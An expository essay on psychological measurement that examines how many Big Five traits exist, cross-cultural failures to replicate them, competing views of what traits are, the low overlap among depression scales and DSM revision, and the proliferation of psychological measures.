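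Parallel analysis is a better rule because it keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size. With 43 unrelated items and 632 people, chance alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 1.55. But even the best rule depends on which items the researcher included. Suppose a questionnaire has two items about humour, which correlate at 0.5 with each other and at zero with everything else. They form a factor with an eigenvalue of 1.5, which parallel analysis would probably discard as noise. Ten such items would give an eigenvalue of 5.5, and humour would count as a basic personality trait. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* concludes that intuition and experience still play an important part in deciding how many factors to keep.

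Jack Block published the best-known critique of the Big Five in 1995, and one of his main objections was to how the words had been selected. Early researchers had kept finding five factors, but several of them had used Cattell's variables, so they agreed partly because they shared a list that Cattell had put together largely by his own judgement. Block also considered five traits too broad to describe people well. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* mentions his further objection that the model had no theory behind it and that five was simply the number of factors researchers had found.

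Costa and McCrae replied that the same factors appear in questionnaires written by psychologists with very different theories, including a set of descriptions that Block himself had used in his research. Goldberg and Saucier asked critics for a better model and an "empirical comparison of alternative scientific models" (quoted in Cutler and Condon). Their 1996 study of 435 adjectives was also partly an answer to Block. They chose the adjectives by asking 25 people how familiar each word was, and still found five factors.

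These replies answer the charge that Cattell's list created the Big Five fairly well, but they are less good at explaining why there should be five factors. When Cutler and Condon extracted only three factors from the 1996 ratings, they got almost exactly the usual agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Adding two more factors barely changed the first three. The evidence for neuroticism and openness as separate traits is therefore weaker, at least in English adjectives.

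### Traits in the language of language models

Language models let researchers analyse far more words than any person could rate. A language model represents a word in context as a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar lists. Researchers can correlate these lists much as they correlate people's ratings.

Cutler and Condon put each of the 435 adjectives into the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] [adjective] personality" and recorded the 1,024 numbers that a model called DeBERTa used to represent the blanks. Of the 94,395 correlations between pairs of adjectives, 75 percent had the same sign as in the human ratings. The first three factors had congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with the factors from the human ratings. This coefficient measures how similar two sets of loadings are, and 1 is a perfect match. The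 three factors resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, but neuroticism and openness hardly appeared.

They then repeated the analysis with nearly all of Allport and Odbert's words, which removed most of the selection Block had complained about. The same three factors appeared again, but the fourth split in two and the fifth matched nothing in the shorter list. *Personality traits across countries* cites survey research in several settings that also replicated only three factors: affiliation, order and dynamism. This agreement makes it more likely that these three are the most robust part of the Big Five, although surveys and language models might share some biases because both depend on how people use words.

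*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) found five main factors close to the Big Five in how large language models describe people. These factors accounted for 74.3 percent of the variation. They may resemble the Big Five because the models' training text includes a great deal of writing about it.

Bouguettaya and Stuart sorted the representations of 2,818 trait words into clusters without using any theory of personality. The most uniform cluster contained words such as "unlovable", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which may have been grouped as much for their prefix as for their meaning. When they also grouped the 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire this way, they found clusters for four of the traits but none for extraversion, one of the three that Cutler and Condon had recovered. They conclude that the Big Five organises personality language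 better than clusters found by machine, but the fit scores on the questionnaire items were almost the same, at 0.312 for the Big Five and 0.308 for the clusters.

Much of the conflict between these studies probably comes from their different methods. Clustering puts each word in a single group, whereas factor analysis allows a word to load on several factors. So researchers who analyse words with language models still have to make many of the decisions that Block criticised, as well as choose a model and a sentence.

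### The Big Five in other societies

If the Big Five are part of human nature, they should appear everywhere. By the time of the Tsimane study, researchers had tested them in more than 50 societies with mostly favourable results, but the participants were largely students or other educated city-dwellers. Results also depended on the method. In Italy, for instance, researchers found neuroticism when they used translated questionnaires but not when they began with Italian words for personality. McCrae and Costa objected that studies based on local words "confound differences in personality structure with differences in personality language".

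The Tsimane hunt, fish and grow food in the lowland forests of Bolivia, and only about a quarter of the adults can read. Gurven and colleagues carefully adapted a standard Big Five questionnaire for them. Bilingual assistants translated it, another translator put it back into Spanish, and the team discussed the differences. Tsimane has no word for "enthusiasm", so "radiates enthusiasm" became a phrase about showing others whatever you want to show. A Tsimane interviewer read the items aloud, and people answered by pointing to a scale with drawings. The team dropped one item, about having an active imagination, because nobody could express it clearly.

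The five traits didn't appear. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, ranged from 0.69 for conscientiousness down to 0.31 for neuroticism. The factors had an average congruence of 0.62 with those of American students, below the usual standard of 0.90 for a good match. The interviewer's own impressions didn't support the model either. People he rated as shy had scored lower on extraversion (−0.58), as one would expect, but also on openness (−0.51) and agreeableness (−0.50).

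Gurven and colleagues checked several explanations for the poor fit. The model fitted no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish. Correcting for a tendency to agree with everything didn't help much, and neither did asking people about their spouses. Leaving out the negatively worded items raised the congruence to 0.76, but that is still a poor match. Instead of five traits, they found two that cut across the usual five. One combined sociability with kindness and originality, and the other was about hard work.

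In a later analysis of the Tsimane data, *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (2018), van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, including Gurven and von Rueden, found a single general factor, which they interpreted as social effectiveness. People's scores on this factor correlated with ratings of how socially engaged they were and overlapped with their spouses' ratings of them. But a general factor can also arise when people rate themselves or others favorably overall, as the classmates in Campbell and Fiske's data seem to have done when they rated honesty. The overlap between spouses doesn't rule this out, since husbands and wives may share a good opinion of each other.

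In *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (Bailey, Walker and colleagues, 2013), self-reports from 110 Ache people in Paraguay also did not support the five-factor model. For three of the five traits, the self-reports did not correlate with other people's ratings of the same person.

Two small societies could be exceptions. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, showed that the difficulty is much more widespread. They combined 29 surveys, mostly face to face, of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. For comparison they used 198,356 volunteers from 14 of these countries who had taken a personality test on a website. Most of the analysis used the same 15 items, three for each trait:

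| | Face-to-face and other field surveys | Website volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Average congruence with American data | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Datasets in which all 15 items went with the intended trait | 2 of 23 | 10 of 14 |

Laajaj and colleagues conclude that cultural differences are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor survey results, since the volunteers came from the same countries. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 81 percent of the volunteers had been to college, compared with 25 percent of respondents in the main group of surveys. The website was also available only in English, Spanish, German and Dutch. However, among survey respondents with a college education, the congruence was still 0.73.

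The interviewers may partly explain these results. In Kenya, where Laajaj and colleagues assigned interviewers at random, differences between interviewers accounted for 9 percent of the variation in scores. In an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers, those who filled in the questionnaire on paper gave slightly more coherent answers than those who were interviewed, but the difference could have been due to chance. No single cause accounts for the results. Laajaj and colleagues say the five factors may be universal but hard to detect with such surveys.

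Ignoring the problem can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about more than the number of traits. In American studies, conscientious people tend to earn more, but in 10 of 14 countries that Laajaj and colleagues examined, conscientiousness had no significant relation to income. The items for conscientiousness were also the ones that most often grouped with the wrong trait, so this result may not mean that hard work goes unrewarded there.

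Even where the structure holds, the scores may not be comparable. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study with large samples from 19 countries, in which the loadings on a short Big Five questionnaire were similar everywhere. But the questionnaire lacked full measurement invariance, so it couldn't show which country was the most extraverted. It was also more reliable in countries with better education. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, reports a comparison of 31 countries in which the loadings matched for every trait except neuroticism.

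Defenders of the Big Five can accept much of this. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* calls personality structure a "near universal", meaning it holds for most groups but not all. *Unusual Configurations* suggests that the number of traits may vary. Two or three factors are enough when people describe politicians they know only from the media, and perhaps all five appear only in complex societies. This would fit the Tsimane results, but it would also mean that there is no single number of traits.

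### Inner cause, summary or network

Psychologists who accept the same five factors can still disagree about what the factors are. McCrae and Costa take a strongly reflective view. *If Gordon Allport was right* explains that in their theory the factors come from Basic Tendencies, inner features of a person that nobody can measure directly. These tendencies appear in habits and attitudes, which differ from person to person. A questionnaire adds up many items so that their individual peculiarities cancel out.

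On another view, a trait is only a summary of behaviour. Calling Anna extraverted just means that she talks a lot, seeks company and enjoys parties more than most people do. Using her extraversion to explain why she went to a party would then be circular. Allport held that the common traits found by factor analysis are abstractions that apply to an average person and don't describe any individual.

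One statistical reason to take Allport's objection seriously is that the Big Five come from correlations across people, which can differ from the pattern within one person. More sociable people might be calmer on average, while Anna is most nervous on the days when she sees the most people. *Conceptual and methodological issues* argues that researchers can test Allport's objection by checking whether the five-factor structure describes individuals.

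On the more recent network view, the feelings, thoughts and behaviours described by the items affect one another directly (Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, 2012). For example, someone who likes people goes to more parties, gets better at conversation, and comes to like people more. On this view, "extraversion" names a cluster of such influences, much as g does in the mutualism model of intelligence.

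The three views lead to different predictions about change. Suppose a course of practice makes Anna enjoy conversation more and changes nothing else directly. On the network view, she should gradually start to enjoy parties too. On the view that an inner tendency causes both, her liking for parties should stay the same, because the course hasn't affected that tendency. On the summary view, her extraversion has already risen a little, because enjoyment of conversation is one of the things it summarises, but this doesn't imply anything about whether she will enjoy parties more.

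Wilt, Condon and colleagues (2012), in *Fundamental Questions in Personality*, agreed with Cramer and colleagues that psychologists should not treat factors as real things inside people. But they argued that the network view left out a better candidate for a common cause. Eysenck and others had proposed that differences in the nervous system produce the main traits. Wilt and colleagues considered the evidence for such biological causes strong, though nobody had yet worked out the exact mechanisms. A biological cause would answer the charge of circularity, because researchers could identify it without relying on the questionnaire answers it was meant to explain.

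One proposed test compares how traits group together. Factor analyses usually group neuroticism with conscientiousness and agreeableness, and extraversion with openness, but Cramer and colleagues' network diagram suggested closer links between extraversion and agreeableness. In 2012 the statistical methods for testing such networks didn't exist. Researchers have since developed some, but however good the methods, questionnaire data can't fully settle whether a trait is a network or a common cause, because both can imply the same correlations, as they do for intelligence.

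### Where personality research agrees

Personality research is much more unified than it was before the Big Five, when each research group tended to have its own list of traits. Different Big Five questionnaires usually rank people similarly, with correlations of around 0.7 to 0.8 for the same trait. Scores are also fairly stable over time. Gurven and colleagues cite a typical correlation of 0.65 between Western adults' scores on two occasions, compared with 0.43 for the 34 Tsimane they retested after about a year.

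The links between traits and life outcomes have also held up. In 2019 the psychologist Christopher Soto published replications of 78 earlier findings that connected the Big Five with outcomes such as health, relationships and success at work, using large samples and plans registered in advance. About 87 percent of the findings replicated, and the effects were typically 77 percent as large as in the original studies. That is a very good record, given how many well-known results in psychology have failed to replicate.

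Success at predicting life outcomes is weaker evidence for the particular five traits. Cutler and Condon complain that studies of life outcomes almost never compare the Big Five with another model, so each new success strengthens the consensus without testing it. Some comparisons could not decide the question anyway. Suppose that income correlates at 0.3 with dominance and at zero with warmth, the factors from the four adjectives. It will correlate at 0.21 with extraversion and at −0.21 with agreeableness. Either pair of traits accounts for 9 percent of the variation in income. One psychologist will report that dominant people earn more and another that outgoing, disagreeable people do, but their predictions for any given person will be identical.

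## Depression: common scales, different symptoms, and a diagnosis revised by committee

Depression scores have more immediate consequences than most personality scores, because doctors and researchers use them to decide who needs treatment, who can enter a drug trial and who has recovered. Yet the most common depression scales cover different symptoms. Psychiatrists also have an official diagnosis of depression, which committees revise under written rules of evidence. The history of that diagnosis is a test of whether deliberate revision can settle what a concept means.

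### How a depression score is made

A depression scale is a list of symptoms with a number for each answer. The Beck Depression Inventory, published in 1961 by the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues, has 21 items that patients answer themselves, each scored from 0 to 3. Someone who scores 1 on ten items and 2 on five others has a total of 20, and a researcher using a cutoff of 14 will count that person as having significant symptoms. The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, from 1960, also produces a total, but a clinician fills it in after interviewing the patient.

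A formal diagnosis instead follows the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, which lists nine symptoms of major depression. A person must have at least five of them for two weeks, including sad mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The person must also have serious difficulty in daily life.

Adding up symptoms treats them as interchangeable, but Fried and Nesse (2014), in *The Impact of Individual Depressive Symptoms on Impairment*, found that symptoms differ in how strongly they are related to impairment. Sad mood contributed 20.9 percent of the variation in impairment that the symptoms explained, and sleeping too much only 0.7 percent, so two people with the same total may be impaired to very different degrees. According to Fried, Flake and Robinaugh (2022), in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations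 of depression measurement*, Max Hamilton called the sum of his scale the "total crude score" and concentrated on four narrower subscales, though nearly everyone who uses the scale now reports the total.

A cutoff adds the assumption that depressed people form a distinct group. If they did, few people should score near the boundary, leaving a dip in the distribution of scores that psychiatrists call a zone of rarity. Fried and colleagues plotted scores from two large datasets and found no dip. Researchers therefore have to set the boundary by convention, and they disagree about where. Across 350 trials that used the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, they applied 28 thresholds, from 5 points to 34.

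### Seven scales and 52 symptoms

Fried (2017), in *The 52 symptoms of major depression*, compared the content of seven common scales and found 52 different symptoms. About 40 percent of them appeared in only one scale, and 12 percent appeared in all seven. To measure how much any two scales had in common, he used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared symptoms, s, by the number of symptoms in either scale. If u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of symptoms found in only the first or only the second scale, the index is:

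J = s / (u₁ + u₂ + s)

Suppose one scale covers sad mood, fatigue, guilt, pessimism and trouble falling asleep, and another covers sad mood, fatigue, weight loss, slowed speech and waking too early. They share two symptoms, and each has three that the other lacks, so the index is 2/(3 + 3 + 2) = 0.25, compared with 1 for two identical lists.

The average overlap across the seven scales was 0.36. Fried published a correction in 2020, and the corrected average may be slightly higher, because the 2022 review gives the most unusual scale an average overlap of 0.31, up from 0.27 in the original article.

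The index also depends on how finely the researcher divides symptoms. If trouble falling asleep and waking too early both count as "poor sleep", the two short lists share three symptoms out of seven, and the index rises from 0.25 to 0.43. In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the items of the same seven scales. The model grouped them into 20 symptoms instead of 52, and the average overlap was 0.57. The Hamilton scale now overlapped least with the others, whereas in Fried's analysis it was the CES-D, a scale for the general population. Fine distinctions therefore explain part of the low overlap, but even with the coarser categories, only six of the 20 symptoms appeared in all seven scales. Low overlap also occurs outside psychiatry. *The 83 symptoms of tinnitus* reports that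 41 of the 83 symptoms in eight questionnaires about ringing in the ears appeared in only one of them.

The depression scales differ largely because their designers had different patients and purposes in mind:

| Scale | Who fills it in | Origin and emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Clinician | Hospital patients with severe depression; visible signs such as weight loss and slowed speech |
| Beck | Patient | Beck's theory of depression; thoughts and feelings such as pessimism and worthlessness |
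| CES-D | Respondent | Screening the general population; everyday troubles such as loneliness |
| Montgomery–Åsberg | Clinician | Symptoms that had improved in 64 patients on antidepressants |

The last of these is good at detecting whether a drug works, but its designers dropped symptoms that the drugs had not changed, no matter how much they troubled patients.

Scales with different contents might still rank people alike, as the batteries of intelligence tests do. Fried and colleagues report that correlations between depression scales are often only about 0.5, and regularly lower. *Vitamin D Deficiency and Depressive Symptomatology in Psychiatric Patients* found higher correlations, from 0.68 to 0.84, among three scales that hospital patients had completed. All three were self-report questionnaires, which probably helped, since Campbell and Fiske had shown how much a shared method can raise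 a correlation. A clinician, by contrast, may disregard a new parent's broken nights, while the parent reports them as a sleep problem. So depression scores have converged to some extent, but much less than intelligence scores have.

Even small differences between scales can affect research results. Drug trials mostly use clinicians' ratings, while trials of behavioural therapy mostly use patients' own. Clinicians' ratings tend to show larger improvements, so comparisons of the two kinds of treatment partly reflect the difference in scales.

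### One diagnosis, a thousand combinations

Under the DSM's rule, 227 combinations of symptoms qualify as depression. There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine symptoms, but 29 of them include neither sad mood nor loss of interest, and the rule requires at least one of the two. Two people who each have five symptoms must share at least one, but they may still have no experience in common. The shared symptom could be disturbed sleep, which the manual counts as a single symptom whether a person sleeps too little or too much.

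In 2015 Fried and Nesse counted the combinations of symptoms in 3,703 patients with major depression, separating symptoms more finely than the diagnostic manual does. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* reports that they found 1,030 combinations and that the most common one accounted for only 1.8 percent of the patients. About half of the combinations occurred in only one patient each. Fried and Nesse concluded that depression "is not a consistent syndrome".

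A count of symptom combinations is weak evidence for that conclusion because it ignores how often each one occurs and how similar they are. The National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* describes a 2024 study in which Spiller and colleagues examined records of 46,259 people who had answered a nine-item questionnaire. They found 222 combinations, nearly all that the rule permits, but the ten most common covered 55.4 percent of the people with depression. In *Does One Treatment Fit All?*, a study of about 900 women with depression around childbirth, 237 of 365 combinations occurred only once, yet almost every woman had both sad mood and loss of interest. That looks more like variation around a core than hundreds of unrelated conditions.

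But the skewed pattern that Spiller and colleagues found does not show that depression is a single illness. They also simulated an invented disorder with five symptoms, and again a few combinations were common and most were rare. Either a shared cause with some random variation or symptoms that affect one another could produce this pattern.

Dropping the symptoms that fit badly is one way to make a diagnosis more uniform. *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression* reports that the nine symptoms don't all measure the same attribute. The researchers obtained a more homogeneous set by removing fatigue, changes in weight and appetite, restlessness or slowing, and feelings of worthlessness and guilt, and by adding irritability and unstable mood. Cronbach's alpha, however, fell from about 0.7 to 0.58, partly because there were fewer symptoms. A patient with severe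 exhaustion and guilt could also reasonably object that the researchers had defined a different condition.

### Why the Hamilton and Beck scales stayed

Researchers have published more than 280 depression measures, but most research relies on a few old ones. Fried and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of antidepressant trials use the Hamilton scale. Quality alone doesn't explain its wide use, since *Depression sum-scores don't add up* cites evidence of poor agreement between raters, poor stability on retesting and poor coverage of symptoms for the Hamilton and Beck scales.

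Old scales appeal to researchers mainly because other people have used them. A company testing a new antidepressant wants to compare its results with those of earlier trials, and a researcher combining many trials wants them all to use the same scale. Each trial that uses the Hamilton scale therefore strengthens the case for using it again. Fried and colleagues accept that this consistency is valuable but think better measurement would be more valuable. Short scales are also easier to use in a busy clinic, which discourages designers from adding missing symptoms.

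Researchers who use the same scale may still measure different things. The Hamilton scale has 12 versions, with 6 to 36 items, and about half of the studies that use it don't specify the version. Hamilton intended it to measure severity in patients who already had a diagnosis, but researchers now commonly use it to tell depressed people from healthy ones.

Hamilton scale scores may not mean the same thing throughout a trial. Cronbach's alpha for the scale often rises from about 0.4 at the start to 0.8 a few weeks later, as patients recover. One likely reason is that trials admit only people with high scores, which restricts the range at the start. But several studies have also found that depression scales lack measurement invariance over time, so a fall from 20 points to 10 need not mean that the same attribute has halved.

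Depression researchers have partly converged on the same scales without agreeing on which symptoms those scales should cover. If researchers choose a scale because everyone else uses it, its popularity isn't evidence that it covers the right symptoms. Research funders have recently tried to require a newer nine-item questionnaire, the PHQ-9, in all the studies they support. That would make studies easier to compare, but it wouldn't settle whether those nine items are the right ones.

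### How committees revise a diagnosis

In the mid-twentieth century, two psychiatrists who interviewed the same patient agreed on the diagnosis little more often than chance would predict. In 1980 the third edition of the DSM replaced loose descriptions with explicit lists of symptoms. Agreement improved, especially when interviewers followed a fixed set of questions, but results from ordinary practice are discouraging. In trials for the fifth edition, two clinicians separately assessed each patient within two days, using their usual methods. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.28 for major depression, compared with 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. If each clinician diagnosed depression in 30 of the same 100 people, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that both diagnosed it in only about 15 people.

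Reliability was never the only goal. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed a way to find out whether a diagnosis picks out a real illness. Psychiatrists would describe the condition, look for laboratory findings, separate it from other disorders, follow patients over time and study their families. A disappointing result would send them back to revise the description, in a process of "continuing self-rectification and increasing refinement". Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, traces how the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler turned this into a list of eight validators, or kinds of evidence, in 1980, and how a version of the list entered the DSM's official guide. The guide gives priority to the validators marked with an asterisk:

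| | Kendler's list, 1980 | Current DSM guide |
|---|---|---|
| Before diagnosis | Family studies; earlier personality; demographic factors; precipitating factors | Illness in relatives\*; social and cultural factors; environmental risks; psychiatric history |
| At diagnosis | Concurrent evidence, not subdivided | Psychological correlates; biological markers\*; other disorders in the same patient; impairment\* |
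| After diagnosis | Stability of the diagnosis; other follow-up data; response to treatment | Stability of the diagnosis\*; course of illness\*; response to treatment\* |

This is much closer to a nomological network than anything underlying the Hamilton scale. It also gives psychiatrists a list of findings that could lead them to change the definition, which Boring's plan for intelligence lacked.

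Validators can conflict. Kendler described two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One was more reliable and better predicted patients' later condition, while the other gave more stable diagnoses and ran more strongly in families. More studies of the same kind can't show whether family history should count for more than later condition. Committees also have to decide how much evidence justifies a change. Rodríguez Puente calls these choices between reasonable options that the evidence leaves open "decision points", and argues that a committee can't reach a conclusion without making value judgments at them. Kendler had conceded this in 1990. The guide doesn't explain why six validators have priority.

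Robins and Guze assumed, before they had any evidence, that mental disorders are separate diseases with biological causes, so they looked for boundaries and laboratory findings. Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, proposed starting instead with a wide range of observations and using statistics to test whether they revealed a category or a continuum. The DSM committees did not adopt his method. Rodríguez Puente suggests that they were reluctant to start from nothing, but the method was also limited, because a researcher who finds a category still knows little about its causes or its usefulness to doctors.

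### Approaching something or wandering

In 2010 Kendler and Michael First, a psychiatrist who had worked on the DSM, compared revising the manual gradually with changing its framework completely. In 2012 Kendler examined Chang's epistemic iteration as a model for psychiatric diagnosis, with the condition that successive revisions must move closer to the truth. A new edition can differ from the last and have more research behind it without meeting that condition.

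When validators conflict, committees may revise a diagnosis back and forth without making progress. Suppose depression runs more strongly in families when it is defined narrowly, but a broad definition better predicts who will respond to treatment. A committee that cares most about family evidence adopts the narrow definition. Ten years later, a committee that cares most about treatment adopts the broad one, and a third committee reverses the change. Each can show that it improved the manual by its preferred standard, but the third has only restored the first committee's definition. For revisions to make progress, either the validators must increasingly support the same definition, or psychiatrists need a stable reason for ranking them.

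So far the validators haven't converged as Robins and Guze expected. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012) quotes an assessment by leaders of the DSM-5 task force that many patients qualify for several diagnoses at once, the same antidepressants help with mood, anxiety and eating disorders, and few disorders are likely to have a single genetic cause. In one large trial, more than half the patients with major depression also had significant anxiety, and these patients were more severely ill and responded less well to treatment than the others.

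These results count in favour of the method in one respect, because psychiatrists made predictions and found that they were wrong. Acting on the results has been harder. When work groups considered replacing the categories of personality disorder with dimensions, concern about institutional costs and resistance from clinicians played a central part in their decision not to. Insurers, regulators and medical schools rely on the categories. Rodríguez Puente thinks values may have taken the place of evidence here, but accepts that researchers still dispute whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the change.

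### Networks, dimensions and biology

Fried and colleagues also propose epistemic iteration for depression scales, but they want researchers to begin with an explicit theory. Their example is a network theory, like those for intelligence and personality, in which symptoms cause one another. Poor sleep makes it hard to concentrate, failures at work bring on guilt, and guilt disturbs sleep. They picture a person's state as a ball in a landscape. A healthy person's landscape has one valley, and the ball rolls back to it after a stressful event. The landscape of someone at risk has a second valley, where the symptoms sustain one another, and a large enough shock can push the ball into it. Under this theory, a psychologist would want to know whether a person has the second valley, even if that person has no symptoms yet.

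This theory fits the findings that individual symptoms have different risk factors and different effects on people's lives. It also explains why a single total score may be a poor summary. But researchers would need to measure each symptom well and many times a day, and most scales ask only one question about each, covering the past week or two. Fried and colleagues present the landscape as an illustration of how a theory could help measurement, and they expect the first such measures to have substantial shortcomings.

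Dimensional systems rate people on scales of severity instead of sorting them into those with and without a disorder. The best known, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), arranges symptoms under broader dimensions, based largely on factor analysis. It groups depression with anxiety disorders, which fits how often the two occur together. The missing zone of rarity is good evidence for treating severity as continuous, but weaker evidence for any particular set of dimensions. Researchers have extracted from one to seven factors from the Hamilton, Beck and CES-D scales, and the factors can differ even between parts of the same sample. HiTOP draws on a much wider range of symptoms, which should help, but its dimensions raise the same question as the Big Five about whether a factor is a cause or a summary.

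Biological criteria would give psychiatrists evidence that doesn't depend on what patients report, but researchers haven't yet found a marker informative enough to diagnose depression in a clinic. Inflammation may play a part in some patients, and several trials are testing anti-inflammatory drugs on people selected for inflammation. But researchers need a measure of depression to find its biological correlates, and *Disentangling depression in women with diabetes* reports that the links between depression and inflammatory markers depended on the measure used. Some researchers also hope to model the brain processes behind symptoms and reclassify patients accordingly. Wiese and Friston point out that such a model couldn't settle every diagnosis, because two people with the same brain activity may both believe that the CIA is following them when only one of them is right.

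### Imperfect categories and real illness

None of this shows that depression isn't real. The National Elf Service warns against confusing the questionnaire with the illness, since people still have weight even if the scale is bad. Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, takes a similar position in the discussion that Phillips and colleagues organised. He compares psychiatrists to three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as they are, the second calls them as he sees them, and the third holds that there are none until he calls them. Frances sides with the second. He is sure that mental illness exists, but he isn't sure that his categories divide it correctly.

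High blood pressure supports this view. It has no sharp boundary with health, and doctors set the cutoff by convention, but it is still a real condition that they can treat. The lack of a zone of rarity therefore counts against treating depression as a separate category, but gives little reason to doubt that it exists. An imprecise diagnosis can also be useful, because doctors can often recognise that someone is ill and needs help without knowing whether the person has one disorder or two.

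Doctors can change the cutoff for high blood pressure without changing what they mean by pressure, and they can check one instrument against another. Psychiatrists can't yet do the same for depression, where switching scales may change which symptoms count. Frances's position doesn't depend on solving this problem, but it gives psychiatrists no way to tell whether the next set of categories divides mental illness better than the last.

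## Why measures multiply instead of replacing one another

Depression researchers have published hundreds of scales but rely mostly on a few old ones. In much of psychology, researchers don't settle on favourites. The psychologist Walter Mischel complained that his colleagues were as unwilling to use one another's measures as one another's toothbrushes. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers use most measures only once or twice. Only seven measures had more than 10,000 recorded uses, and five of those are wholly or partly about depression.

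### Counting constructs and measures

Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count in *A Fragmented Field*, which combines two American Psychological Association databases covering about thirty years. PsycTests catalogues measures and their constructs, and PsycInfo records which measures each study used. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and use most of the measures very few times. They also found that the field has become more fragmented rather than moving towards common standards.

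*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) cites PsycTests totals of more than 43,000 measures and 38,000 constructs. That is little more than one measure per construct, so psychologists seem to add a new construct with nearly every new test, rather than mainly producing rival tests of the same few constructs.

These totals don't show how fragmented the field is, because psychologists could have thousands of measures and still do nearly all their research with one. A common solution is Shannon entropy, which depends on each measure's share of all uses, pᵢ:

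H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Dividing H by its maximum, ln n for n measures, gives an index from 0 to 1. If researchers use four measures 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent of the time, H is 0.59, its maximum is 1.39, and the index is 0.42. If they use all four equally often, the index is 1.

Elson and colleagues used a normalised index of this kind and found that fragmentation had stayed fairly constant. But 400 equally popular measures would also give an index of 1, the same as four. Anvari and colleagues switched to the Hill-Shannon number, which ecologists use for the diversity of species:

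D = e^H

D is the number of equally popular measures that would have the same entropy. It is 1.8 for the field in which one measure has 85 percent of the uses, 4 for the field with four equally popular measures, and 400 for the field with 400. The online supplement to *A fragmented field* gives a D of 1,626 for psychology as a whole and these figures for five subfields:

| Subfield | D |
|---|---|
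| Personality and social psychology | 919 |
| Industrial and organizational psychology | 671 |
| Health and clinical psychology | 499 |
| Educational and developmental psychology | 429 |
| Cognitive psychology | 132 |

Arslan (2025), one of the researchers, suggests that educational psychology may be less fragmented than organizational psychology because inventing an IQ test for a single study is harder than inventing a questionnaire. In *Read my lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier version of the study as showing that organizational psychology has been the most fragmented of the five fields for over twenty years. But the supplement shows much more fragmentation in personality and social psychology, so the ranking may depend on which index and years researchers choose.

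The databases have gaps. Around 2016, according to Arslan, new measures overwhelmed the Association's staff, who raised the standard for including one. The roughly exponential growth in the records then stopped, which readers could easily mistake for the start of a consensus. To compare the years fairly, the researchers reduced the data to samples of similar size or completeness. Arslan adds that counting translations and revisions as the same measure as the original lowers the totals. But the databases mostly omit the small changes that researchers make to a scale or laboratory task for a single study. Such changes are common in laboratory tasks, so the low figure for cognitive psychology may be partly an undercount.

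### The jingle and jangle fallacies

As measures multiply, researchers can wrongly assume that measures with the same name measure the same thing (the jingle fallacy) or that measures with different names measure different things (the jangle fallacy).

The first mistake is easy to make because many tests share a name. Elson and colleagues found 15 different tests in PsycTests called "job satisfaction scale" and 19 called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire". The 15 job satisfaction tests might all rank workers alike, so a shared name doesn't prove there is a problem. Two personality inventories provide a clearer case. Both have an orderliness scale, but one asks about cleanliness, with items such as "leave a mess in my room", and the other asks about attachment to tradition, with items such as "dislike routine". A tidy person who hates routine would score high on the first and low on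 the second, so a reviewer who averaged studies that used the two scales would be mixing two traits.

Bowling and colleagues describe a likely jangle case in research on aggression at work. Until the late 1990s, most researchers studied mistreatment at work as "interpersonal conflict". Over the next decade, others introduced incivility, abusive supervision, social undermining and ostracism. The questionnaires for several of these include items about being isolated by others. Bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict also have similar correlations with job satisfaction and with mental and physical well-being. The new concepts were still useful, because researchers studying abusive supervision began to compare mistreatment by a boss with mistreatment by colleagues, and work on ostracism drew attention to people who are ignored. Reviewers pointed out the overlap more than a decade ago,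 but nobody has worked out which distinctions to keep.

Hartman's *Beyond redundancy* (2026) discusses a case that is hard to classify, commitment to an employer. Researchers divide it into emotional attachment, a sense of obligation, and what the employee would lose by leaving. The first two correlate at about 0.63, and the third is only weakly related to either. So the word "commitment" covers at least two different things, though two of its three parts may be nearly the same.

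### Looking for duplicates in the wording

Testing tens of thousands of measures against one another on real people would be prohibitively expensive. Language models offer a cheaper way to look for duplicates, because researchers can compare the models' representations of whole items, much as they did with single trait words. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) did this for 4,452 personality items from 459 scales. They represented each scale by the average of its items, represented its name separately, and looked for pairs of scales with similar names but different items, or similar items but different names.

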